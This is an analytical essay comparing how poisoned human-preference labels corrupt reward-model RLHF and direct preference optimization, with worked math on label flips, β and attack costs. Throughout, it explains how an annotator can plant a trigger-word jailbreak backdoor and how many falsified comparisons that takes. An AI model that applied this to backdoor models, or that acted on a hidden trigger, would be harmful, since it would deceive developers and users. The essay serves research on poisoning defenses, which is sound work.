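# Poisoned preference comparisons in reward-model RLHF and in direct preference optimization

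## Learning from comparisons with and without a reward model

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. A model that has learned to continue text from a large corpus writes fluently, but many of its answers are unhelpful, false or harmful. To correct this, developers show people pairs of answers and record which one they prefer. A *comparison* is one such record: a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as better. Developers use comparisons in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate network, the *reward model*, to score answers in agreement with the labels. They then train the language model to write answers that score well, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the comparisons, without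 a reward model.

Both methods depend on honest labels. A *poisoned* comparison is one that an attacker has falsified, and the *poisoning rate* is the share of such comparisons in the training data. The question here is which method is easier to corrupt with poisoned comparisons, and whether a reward model weakens or strengthens their effect on the finished model.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found that a poisoning rate of 0.5% was enough to mislead a reward model, but that a language model trained on such a reward model with PPO picked up the planted behavior only at about 5%. For DPO, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reported that 0.5% was enough when the attacker chose the most influential comparisons. The tenfold difference between PPO and DPO suggests that a reward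 model protects the language model trained on it, even though the reward model itself is easily corrupted, but judging this requires knowing how each method uses a comparison and what each percentage counts.

### Where the comparisons come from

Both studies used data that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected at the AI company Anthropic and described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers wrote a message to a language model, chose between two possible replies, and continued the conversation. In one task they picked the more helpful reply. In the other they tried to provoke harmful behavior and picked the more harmful reply, so the reply they rejected is treated as the better one in training. The poisoning studies used 42,537 of these harmlessness comparisons, so 0.5% is about 212 comparisons and 5% is about 2,100.

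That is a lot of labels, but one person could perhaps supply them. Early in the project, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, an average of some 4% each. One of them could have come close to the higher rate by labeling every comparison falsely, if nobody noticed. Rando and Tramèr call rates of this size probably impractical, but that seems less certain when so few workers supply most of the data. Bai and colleagues screened workers only by spot-checking their writing, not by the quality of their labels. When they later compared labels, workers and researchers agreed only 63% of the time, so a few hundred wrong labels would not stand out.

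*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, and these labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Each labeler ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and the developers turned every ranking into all its possible pairs. Nine answers give 36 pairs, so one dishonest ranking could add up to 36 poisoned comparisons to the data.

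### From labels to scores

To turn labels into scores, both methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of both answers doesn't change the probability. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, which makes DPO possible.

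A reward model is typically a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They train it to make the observed labels as probable as it can under the Bradley–Terry formula. With A as the answer marked better and B as the other, the loss to minimize is

reward-model loss = − average of log σ(r(A) − r(B))

where the average runs over all comparisons in the data. In words, the loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong. A lead of two points in the right direction costs 0.13, while the same lead in the wrong direction costs 2.13. Flipping a label exchanges A and B in this formula and leaves everything else as it was.

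### From scores to a policy

The next stage trains the language model itself. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning this model is the *policy*, written π, and π(y) is the probability that it answers a given prompt with y. Training starts from a *reference model*, π_ref, which is usually the language model after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity to maximize is

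PPO objective = average of r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the average runs over prompts and over answers that the policy writes during training. The first term is the score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model: its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets its strength. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization, in which the policy finds answers that score well without being good. The strength varies a great deal in practice. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001 and thought that it might be unnecessary altogether.

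### Removing the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution, at least on paper. For a given prompt, define

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra turns the PPO objective for that prompt into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt. The policy does not affect Z, and the divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. So π_opt is the best possible policy. It takes the reference model and reweights each answer by the exponential of its reward. The reweighting can be drastic: at β = 0.1, an answer that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of e^10, or about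 22,000.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the number of possible answers is astronomically large. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the term with Z is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a label in terms of the policy alone. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives the loss for DPO:

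DPO loss = − average of log σ( β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) )

The expression β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the *implicit reward*, which replaces the reward model's score. DPO trains the model so that the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference model, is higher than the rejected answer's. It needs no separate network and no sampling of new answers. At β = 0.1, the value that Pathmanathan and colleagues used in most of their experiments, a lead of one point in implicit reward requires the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) to be larger for the preferred answer by the same factor of 22,000. Because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments in which the model writes, a preferred answer of 100 tokens can reach this factor with a rise of only roughly 10% per token.

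Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, note that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy. If both methods reached that policy from the same comparisons, with networks able to represent it, a poisoned comparison would do the same damage in each. Any difference in vulnerability must therefore come from limited data, networks that cannot represent every reward or policy, training that stops early, or PPO learning from different answers and possibly different prompts. Limited data and the limits of the networks matter even without an attacker. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared the methods under simplified assumptions and found that RLHF's error depends on how many features describe the reward, while DPO's depends on how many describe the policy.

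### What an attacker can falsify

The simplest attack flips labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, formally define it as swapping which answer is marked preferred and which rejected in at most K of N comparisons, without changing the text of the prompts or answers. The poisoning rate is therefore at most K/N. They distinguish this from random label noise, which comes from annotators' honest mistakes, because an attacker can choose the comparisons that push training toward a particular target. If an attacker picks comparisons at random and changes only the labels, the effect on the data is the same as that of careless annotation, so studies of label error are also relevant to poisoning.

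Flipping can be combined with a *trigger*, a string that the attacker adds to the prompt. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, a dishonest annotator writes a prompt that asks for something harmful, appends a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as better. The attacker wants the reward model to rank answers correctly on ordinary prompts but reverse the ranking when the word is present, so that the language model eventually trained with it gives harmful answers only when it sees the word. Planted behavior that appears only with the trigger is a *backdoor*. A *universal backdoor* works on any prompt, including prompts on topics absent from the poisoned data. Flips without a trigger are harder to hide because their effects appear on ordinary prompts, where the developer is likely to test.

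A stronger attacker adds or replaces whole comparisons, and so controls the prompt, both answers and the label. Kusaka and colleagues consider this less realistic than an annotator who can only set labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues call triggers less practical because the annotator must be able to alter prompts. Whether an annotator can do so depends on the pipeline. At Anthropic, the same worker wrote the prompt and judged the answers, which is enough for a trigger attack. Most of OpenAI's prompts for InstructGPT came from customers, with a limit of 200 per user. Customers could insert a trigger but not label the answers, which was done by labelers who wrote only some of the prompts. Rando and Tramèr suggest separating prompt writing from labeling as a defense.

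An annotator usually has no control over the answers being compared. In the Anthropic data, the developer's own models wrote both replies, so a dishonest annotator could reward a harmful reply only if the models had produced one. PPO adds another step between the attacker and the finished model, in which the policy writes new answers and the reward model scores them without human involvement. A backdoor can form only if the policy produces a harmful answer to a prompt containing the trigger and the corrupted reward model scores that answer above the alternatives. The attacker can influence this only indirectly, through what the reward model has learned and any prompts the developer reuses.

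RLHF pipelines differ in whether PPO reuses the reward model's training prompts. Rando and Tramèr assumed that it does, following Bai and colleagues, who reused theirs. But Bai and colleagues also mixed 369,000 prompts written by a language model into 137,000 from the comparison data. If the generated prompts contained no triggers, a poisoning rate of 5% among the comparisons would shrink to about 1.4% among the PPO prompts. Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO on a separate set of 31,000 customer prompts. A trigger planted by a labeler would not have appeared in that set, so the policy would have had little opportunity to learn how the reward model responds to it. DPO trains the final model directly on the altered prompt and both answers, so the harmful answer gains probability even if the model would hardly ever have written it on its own.

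### Measuring the damage

Reward models are usually evaluated by accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Rando and Tramèr calculate it once on the original test prompts and once with the trigger added to all of them. A successful backdoor leaves the first accuracy unchanged and lowers the second. An unpoisoned reward model reaches only about 73% on these data, so a completely successful backdoor, which reverses every ranking when the trigger is present, would lower accuracy to about 27% rather than zero. Below 50%, the reward model ranks the worse answer higher more often than not. Accuracy also ignores the size of the difference between the two scores, which matters because PPO trains on the scores themselves.

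A language model doesn't score answers, so both studies score its answers with a *clean reward model*, trained on unpoisoned data. Rando and Tramèr have each poisoned model answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and they remove the trigger before scoring so that only the answers can affect the difference in scores. Pathmanathan and colleagues use 200 prompts and report the difference between the two scores as a single number. Plain flips have no trigger, so for these they subtract the score of the poisoned model's answer from the score of an unpoisoned model's answer to the same prompt. Below, *clean-reward gap* refers to either difference. Using a difference makes sense because comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant, which subtraction removes. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of two points means that the clean reward model predicts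 an 88% preference for the higher-scoring answer.

However, score gaps from different studies are not directly comparable, because two reward models can spread their scores differently. A clean reward model also makes mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that theirs strongly favored a polished answer with subtle errors over an honest admission of ignorance, and concluded that such models do not withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. Averaging over a couple of hundred prompts reduces the random mistakes but not the systematic ones.

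As a check, Pathmanathan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how harmful each answer was. A rating of 1 means the model declined the request or steered away from it, and 5 means it completely fulfilled a forbidden request. Because this method rates the answer itself, it can show that a model is harmful in absolute terms, not merely worse than before. They found the two measures consistent.

### Filters and amplifiers

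We can use these measures to compare the poison's effect before and after each stage of training. A stage is a *filter* if it reduces the effect and an *amplifier* if it makes the effect larger or broader. The amount of an effect is how strongly behavior changes at a given poisoning rate, or equivalently how much poison a given change requires. Its breadth is the range of prompts and topics on which the change appears. One stage can reduce the amount and increase the breadth, for instance if it removes weak poisoning but turns strong poisoning on a few topics into a backdoor that works on all topics. Asking only whether the reward model protects or endangers the language model would miss such a case.

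The rise in the poisoning threshold from 0.5% before PPO to 5% after it does not necessarily show that PPO filters out small amounts of poison, because the two thresholds use different measures with criteria that are not equivalent. The reward model is judged by its accuracy and the language model by the clean-reward gap. A reward model with 40% accuracy when the trigger is present counts as broken, but it still ranks the harmless answer higher in two pairs out of five, so a policy trained on its scores gets a mixed signal. DPO has no intermediate stage to measure, so any comparison between the two methods has to relate the poisoned data directly to the finished model's answers.

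## How one flipped comparison changes each kind of model

In theory, reward-model RLHF and direct preference optimization produce the same final model from the same poisoned comparisons. This is easiest to see when the reward model and the policy are both linear. Training then amounts to logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features, and a flipped label has the same effect in both methods.

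### One regression, two methods

Suppose that a fixed vector of numbers ψ(y), the features, describes each answer y to a prompt. A linear reward model scores the answer with a weighted sum, r(y) = w·ψ(y), and training has to find the weights w. A log-linear policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ(y)), and training has to find θ. Let the reference model have the same form with parameters θ_ref, and write Δψ for ψ(A) − ψ(B), the difference between the features of the two answers in a comparison. The two methods then give a label in favor of A these probabilities:

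reward model: σ(w·Δψ)

DPO: σ(β(θ − θ_ref)·Δψ)

The formulas are the same if w = β(θ − θ_ref). Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) prove this in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* and use it to analyze both methods together when some labels are corrupt. Both methods fit the same formula to the same labels, so they produce the same w however many labels are false.

RLHF still has to turn w into a policy. The exact solution of the PPO objective multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β). For a log-linear policy, this adds w/β to θ_ref. DPO also ends with θ = θ_ref + w/β, so the two policies are identical. This match depends on the KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues analyze a version of RLHF without the penalty, which selects the policy with the highest estimated reward or the highest reward under a pessimistic estimate. That policy will generally differ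 from DPO's even though w is the same.

The equivalence doesn't require linearity, so it can extend to neural networks. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, the two methods reach equally good policies if the reward model and the policy can both represent the truth. The same holds if neither can, provided that both can express the same set of reward functions. This case is closer to a poisoned dataset, whose labels may not fit any reward function that the networks can represent.

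### What a flip does to the gradient

Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters against its gradient, the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how one flip changes this vector in log-linear DPO. Let o be 1 if the label favors A and −1 if it favors B, and let m be A's lead over B in implicit reward. The comparison then contributes

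−oβ σ(−om) Δψ

to the gradient. A flip replaces o with −o. Because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, the contribution changes by

oβΔψ

which does not depend on θ. The flip shifts the gradient by the same vector at the beginning of training and at the end.

Flipping a label changes the comparison's weight in the gradient by the same total amount even when the model already predicts the comparison well, so that the honest label has hardly any influence on training. Suppose that A leads by three points and the label correctly favors A. The honest label has a weight of only 0.05. After the flip, the comparison has a weight of 0.95 in the opposite direction, a total change of 1. If the two answers are level, the weight is 0.5 before the flip and 0.5 in the opposite direction after it, so the total change is again 1. A flip removes an honest label and adds a false one, and their weights always sum to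 1. An attacker who adds a new comparison only adds a false label, whose weight depends on what the model has already learned.

In an appendix, Yang, Xu and Lai derive the matching result for a linear reward model, where a flip shifts the gradient by oΔψ. The factor β is missing only because w and θ have different units.

The constant shift gives a lower limit on the number of flips. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at parameters θ†, where the gradient of the unpoisoned loss is g†. Training can end there only if the gradient of the poisoned loss is zero, so the shifts from all the flips must add up to −g†. Yang, Xu and Lai scale the feature vectors to have length at most 1. Then Δψ has length at most 2, one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, and the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips, where ‖g†‖ is the length of g†. This minimum is achievable only if the data contain enough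 comparisons whose shifts all have the maximum length and point in the direction of −g†. Otherwise, the attack takes more flips or is impossible.

In a neural network, the features change during training, so the shift from a flip depends on the current parameters. A zero gradient at θ† then no longer guarantees that training ends there. Yang, Xu and Lai point out that, for RLHF, their result covers only the training of the reward model. The error then passes through a second stage, where the optimizer, the KL penalty and the limits of the policy can all alter it. Their experiments on real comparisons use a log-linear policy on top of a frozen text encoder, so they test the algebra but not how a full language model behaves.

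### From a majority of labels to a harmful answer

As an invented example, suppose a prompt containing a backdoor trigger has only two possible answers, one harmful and one harmless, and 60% of the relevant comparisons favor the harmful one. The reward model's loss is lowest when its predicted probability matches this share, so σ(gap) = 0.6 and the harmful answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405 points. DPO's loss is lowest at the same gap in implicit reward.

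If the reference model gives the harmful answer a probability of 5%, its odds are 1 to 19. The optimal policy multiplies these odds by exp(0.405/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 58, which raises the odds to roughly 3 to 1 and the probability to about 75%. At β = 1 the factor is only 1.5, and the probability rises to about 7%. Reward-model RLHF and direct preference optimization both give these results. The table also covers the cases where the labels are evenly split or favor the harmless answer.

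| Labels favoring the harmful answer | Its probability at β = 0.1 | Its probability at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.09% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 75% | 7.3% |

With 100 such comparisons, flipping 20 labels moves the policy from the top row to the bottom one. At β = 0.1, this turns an answer the policy would almost never write into its usual answer. At β = 1, the answer's probability roughly doubles, but a test could easily miss the change. Rando and Tramèr, for example, decode greedily, so the model always writes its most probable next token. With only two possible answers, greedy decoding would show no effect until the harmful answer's probability passed 50%.

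The table also shows why a trigger is so useful to an attacker. A low β strengthens whichever answer has the majority, so it makes the model safer when most labels are honest and more dangerous when most are false. An attacker who controls only 0.5% of all comparisons may have supplied every one that contains the trigger, and so have the majority on triggered prompts. The honest comparisons still matter, because a network that learns to prefer harmless answers on ordinary prompts will carry some of that preference over to triggered ones. The 60% in the example is a crude way to represent these opposing influences.

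When all the labels for a pair favor the same answer and nothing else limits the gap between the two answers, there is no finite optimum, because widening the gap always lowers the loss. This helps explain why the example with β = 1 appears to conflict with *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the methods are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy itself prefers the answer that the labels favor. The example violates that condition, since 60% of the labels favor the harmful answer but the optimal policy gives it a 7% probability. The paper concludes that DPO then pursues a different objective, increasing the favored answer's advantage over the reference model without regard to the optimum. In the example, however, the 40% of labels favoring the other answer stop the increase, and DPO settles at the same 7%. The paper's argument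 seems to fit one-sided labels better. With those, the gap in a separate reward model also grows without limit, so the outcome depends on how long each method trains.

### The role of β

The table suggests that flips have more effect when β is smaller, and Pathmanathan and colleagues also measured stronger poisoning at lower β. Yang, Xu and Lai remark instead that a smaller β makes each flip weaker, so an attacker may need more flips. Their remark holds for a fixed g†, but g† itself depends on β.

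Take n comparisons of the same two answers, all of which honestly favor the harmless one. The attacker wants to reduce the log-odds of the harmless answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the harmful answer's) by s relative to the reference model. After k flips, the optimal policy changes these log-odds by ln((n − k)/k)/β. Setting this equal to −s and solving for k gives

flips needed = n·σ(βs)

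With n = 100 and s = 3, this is 57.4 at β = 0.1 and 95.3 at β = 1, so the attacker has to flip 58 labels in the first case and 96 in the second. The number of flips needed rises with β, from a bare majority when β is near zero to nearly every label when β is large.

The gradient leads to the same answer. Measured along the log-odds, the unpoisoned loss has a gradient of size nβσ(βs) at the attacker's target, which is 5.7 at β = 0.1 and 95.3 at β = 1. One flip changes this gradient by β. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 therefore makes each flip ten times weaker, but it makes the gradient that the flips must cancel almost 17 times smaller. Dividing the gradient by the effect of one flip leaves nσ(βs), which increases with β. The lower bound ‖g†‖/(2β) also increases with β, and it is exact in this example if Δψ has its maximum length of 2.

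Varying β while holding g† fixed therefore compares different targets. An attacker cares about what the finished model writes, and for a fixed change in the model's answers, a smaller β makes the attack easier. These figures leave out the ridge penalty, a term that Yang, Xu and Lai add to keep θ close to θ_ref. The penalty becomes important in the formal results on corrupted comparisons.

### Sampling as a possible filter

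The analysis so far has assumed that both methods have access to every possible answer. In practice, PPO learns only from answers the policy writes, and the policy may never write a rare one.

In another invented example, PPO goes once through all the triggered prompts, about 213 at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 2,127 at 5%, and samples one answer to each. Suppose the policy initially has a 0.1% chance of writing the kind of harmful answer that the reward model favors. The expected number of such answers is then 0.2 at the lower poisoning rate and 2.1 at the higher one, and the chance of seeing at least one is about 19% and 88%, respectively. If the initial chance were 5%, the expected numbers would be about 11 and 106, so even the lower poisoning rate would provide some examples to learn from. If PPO used a separate set of prompts without the trigger, all these numbers would be zero.

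Rare answers also slow down training on average, not just in unlucky runs. For two answers, let p be the probability of the harmful one and let gap be its lead in reward. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds is

p(1 − p) · gap

so an answer with a probability of 0.001 receives almost no push, however highly the reward model scores it. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) gives a more general result: the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the rewards of the policy's likely answers have a small standard deviation, and this applies to PPO too. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient of a whole batch, but this does not rescue the affected prompts, because the other prompts in the batch still dominate.

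The push toward an answer grows as the answer becomes more common. In the two-answer case, with plain gradient ascent on the log-odds and no KL penalty, a harmful answer that starts at 0.1% takes about 40 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 5%. Most of that time passes while the answer is still rare. In a training run of fixed length, sampling could therefore keep a backdoor from appearing at one poisoning rate but allow a strong one at a somewhat higher rate. Learning from one triggered prompt can also make harmful answers more likely on the others, which would make the transition between those two outcomes sharper.

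Rando and Tramèr explain part of their results in a similar way. They think more poisoned comparisons help PPO find and settle on the harmful behavior because they supply more triggered prompts on which it earns a high reward. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the backdoor failed after one pass through the prompts and appeared after two. But the number of sampled answers cannot be the whole explanation. Two passes over the roughly 1,276 triggered prompts at 3% give more answers than one pass over the 2,127 at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. A higher rate also made the reward model more confident in its reversed rankings, which increases the gap in the formula above.

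Their starting policy may also have written harmful answers more often than once in a thousand attempts. For simplicity, they left the poisoned comparisons in the data for fine-tuning before PPO, so the model had already trained on the preferred harmful answers to triggered prompts. They report that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data. Without knowing how often the policy wrote harmful answers at the start of PPO, it is hard to say how much sampling contributed to the resistance they found.

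DPO has no such search. Each pass over 213 poisoned comparisons trains the policy on a preferred harmful text from every one, however improbable those texts were. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every comparison has a weight of one half in the gradient. In the two-answer case, the initial push on the log-odds is β/2 whether the harmful answer has a probability of 0.05 or 0.001.

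However, training on a harmful text does not guarantee that the model will write it. DPO's loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other, so it can fall while both probabilities go down, as long as the rejected answer loses more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this drop in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement, and reports severe cases even after training on a single prompt with one-token answers. In a poisoned pair the rejected answer is often a refusal, so DPO could make refusals less likely without making the attacker's preferred text more likely. The lost probability would go to other answers, which might be harmful, harmless or nonsensical.

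### Generalization, capacity and stopping

PPO's dependence on new answers can also help the attacker. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, when the policy can adjust each answer separately, DPO gets no signal about an answer that is absent from the data and does not adjust it. In a real network, changes do spread to similar answers, but DPO never scores the results. A reward model can score any answer, so if it has learned that harmful answers are better when the trigger is present, PPO can reinforce harmful answers that no annotator ever saw. The reward model may therefore widen the range of harmful answers that the poison affects, even while sampling limits the size of the effect. Earlier work reviewed by Yang, Zhang and colleagues supports this idea. It found that DPO's implicit reward generalizes considerably worse than a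 separate reward model when the test data differ from the training data, although it studied preference learning in general and not backdoors.

The two kinds of network also differ in what they learn easily. Shi and colleagues find no difference in how much data each method needs for the simplest linear models, but they do find one when the policy writes an answer one token at a time. The reward model only scores the finished answer, while the policy has to choose each token according to how good the possible continuations are, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy. They construct a two-token task in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error can fall to the order of k·log(d)/n, while DPO's cannot fall below the order of d/n. They also trained GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on 1,000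 to 9,000 comparisons and found that a reward model learned the preferences better than DPO when data were scarce.

More efficient learning helps when the labels are correct, but it could help or hurt when the data is poisoned. A trigger is a very simple feature, and it reverses the ranking by a simple rule. A reward model that can learn simple rules from few comparisons may also learn this one from few poisoned comparisons, which would fit Rando and Tramèr's finding that poisoning just 0.5% of the data easily misled their reward models. Limits on the networks can also favor either method. Shi and colleagues show that, with clean data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the policy is too limited to represent the optimum, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF if only the reward model is too limited. A reward model that cannot represent the trigger would block the backdoor, but one that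 cannot distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones might spread the damage to both.

Finally, neither method trains all the way to the optimum. At the β of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a reward gap of 0.405 would change the log-odds by 405 in the exact solution. No practical PPO run comes close to this, so with such a weak penalty the length of training limits the change in the policy far more than β does. The length of training also matters in DPO, perhaps especially for rare false labels. Once the model ranks the honest comparisons correctly by three points, each of them has a weight of 0.05 in the gradient. A poisoned comparison whose responses the model still ranks correctly by the same margin has a weight of 0.95, about 20 times as large. If a trigger distinguishes the poisoned prompts, the network can fit their false labels without losing accuracy elsewhere. If the attacker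 only flips labels, the gradients from similar honest comparisons oppose the change. The reward model's loss has the same weights, so stopping early limits the effect of the poison there too. But in RLHF the reward model's error reaches the policy only through PPO, and a short PPO run can end before that happens.

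## What the mathematical results say about corrupted comparisons

Two theoretical papers from 2025 found differences in how corrupted comparisons affect reward-model RLHF and DPO, but in opposite directions. In the first, an attacker may need more poisoned comparisons to control a DPO model. In the second, DPO has the weaker guarantee when some labels are false. These differences seem to come from additions to the basic methods, namely a penalty on the parameters in the first paper and a cautious way of choosing the policy in the second. With linear models, neither basic method should be easier to corrupt, because a reward model and DPO fit the same regression to the same labels.

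### The cost of forcing a target policy

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) count how many comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset so that training produces a chosen target policy, such as one with a backdoor. The attack succeeds if the trained policy's answer probabilities are within a small distance ε of the target's.

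This attacker knows the existing data, the reference model and the training method, and can find two answers with any desired difference in features. An annotator has much less freedom. The paper leaves for future work the attacks that only flip labels.

Both methods minimize the summed loss over all comparisons plus a ridge penalty, which grows with the square of the parameters' length:

reward model: (λ/2) ‖w‖²

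DPO: (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_ref‖²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pulls the reward model toward giving every answer the same score and pulls DPO toward the reference model. This penalty is separate from the KL penalty.

The ridge penalty is what makes the attack expensive. Suppose that training ends at the reward weights w, and let m be the lead that these weights give to the answer marked better in a comparison. The gradient is zero at the end of training, and taking its inner product with w gives

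sum of m / (1 + e^m) = λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over all comparisons, honest and poisoned. The left side measures how strongly the comparisons hold the weights in place against the penalty. A single comparison contributes at most 0.278, a maximum that Nika and colleagues write as ξ_max. It reaches this maximum at a lead of about 1.28 points, where the model gives the label a probability of 78%. At larger leads the model already fits the label so well that the comparison has little influence. Keeping the weights at w therefore takes at least λ‖w‖²/0.278 comparisons. The same argument for DPO gives at least λ‖θ − θ_ref‖²/0.278.

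When there are no honest comparisons, an attacker can achieve these minimums, apart from rounding. For example, suppose that λ = 1, β = 0.1, the target policy's parameters are at a distance D = 10 from the reference model's, and the reward model and the policy use the same features. The reward weights that lead to this policy then have length βD = 1, and the attacker needs 4 comparisons to control the reward model but 360 to control DPO. The smallest attack repeats a single comparison, which a developer could catch by removing duplicates, although an attacker could vary the wording.

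Real datasets also contain honest comparisons. For DPO, Nika and colleagues assume the best case for the attacker, in which each of the N existing comparisons helps as much as an added one could. They therefore subtract N from the minimum. For the reward model they derive an upper limit on the attacker's cost, which allows for existing comparisons that oppose the target as strongly as possible. Dividing one by the other gives their main result:

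n_DPO ≥ κ₁ · n_RLHF, where κ₁ = (λD² − 0.278N) / (λ‖w‖² + 2N‖w‖)

Here n_DPO and n_RLHF are the smallest numbers of added comparisons needed for the attack to succeed. The formula leaves out the allowed distance ε, and including it would only make κ₁ smaller. Because κ₁ grows with D, the authors conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the reference model. They interpret this as DPO having a stronger tendency to stay close to its starting point.

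### How far away the target must be

The theorem is informative only if κ₁ is positive, which requires a distance of more than √(0.278N/λ). With λ = 1 and the 42,537 harmlessness comparisons that Rando and Tramèr used, the distance must exceed about 109. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this condition but consider it mild because an attacker's target usually differs greatly from the reference model.

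A distance of 109 is large, though. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so moving the parameters this far can change the log-odds between two answers by up to 218. At β = 0.1, that changes the difference in implicit reward by up to about 22 points, and a lead of three points already corresponds to a 95% preference. The change is smaller for answers with similar features, so a distance above 109 is still possible.

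DPO is the safer method only if κ₁ exceeds 1. The table gives κ₁ for the same dataset with λ = 1, β = 0.1 and shared features.

| Distance from the reference model | κ₁ |
|---|---|
| 100 | negative (no information) |
| 200 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 |
| 8,600 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 |

At a distance of 200, the theorem guarantees only that an attack on DPO takes at least 1.7% as many comparisons as an attack on RLHF. It shows that DPO is harder to attack only at distances beyond about 8,600, and at β = 1 it doesn't show this at any distance. Yang and colleagues used a stronger ridge penalty in experiments on defenses against label flips. They set λ to 0.001 for the average loss, which corresponds to about 43 for the summed loss here and would lower the two thresholds to about 17 and 200.

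These results don't show that DPO is easier to attack, because κ₁ compares a low estimate for one method with a high estimate for the other. For reward weights of length 1, the high estimate allows for an attacker who adds 305,500 comparisons, seven times the existing data. But Rando and Tramèr misled their reward models by poisoning 0.5% of the data.

Standard DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues introduced it, has no ridge penalty, so λ is zero. This makes the lower bound for DPO vacuous at every distance, so the theorem does not apply.

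### The penalty behind the gap

The two loss functions allow a more direct test, which Nika and colleagues do not carry out. If the reward model and the policy share their features, we can substitute w = β(θ − θ_ref) into DPO's loss. The part that depends on the comparisons then becomes identical to the reward model's loss, while the ridge penalty becomes

(λ/2) ‖θ − θ_ref‖² = (λ / 2β²) ‖w‖²

DPO with penalty λ is therefore the same as a reward model with penalty λ/β². At β = 0.1, DPO's effective penalty is 100 times as strong, which explains, apart from rounding, why the attacker in the example needed 360 comparisons instead of 4. It also explains why the largest possible value of κ₁ approaches 1/β² as the distance grows.

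A developer could remove the difference by making DPO's λ smaller by a factor of β². The two losses would then be identical, and an attacker would need the same added comparisons to reach the same policy, with or without honest data. The gap in the theorem therefore seems to come from using the same λ for parameters on different scales.

This choice also gives β an odd effect. With no honest data, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 cuts the number of poisoned comparisons needed to make reward-model RLHF produce a given policy by a factor of 100, but doesn't change the number needed for DPO. Without a ridge penalty, a smaller β makes the attack easier in both methods, which fits Pathmanathan and colleagues' measurements better.

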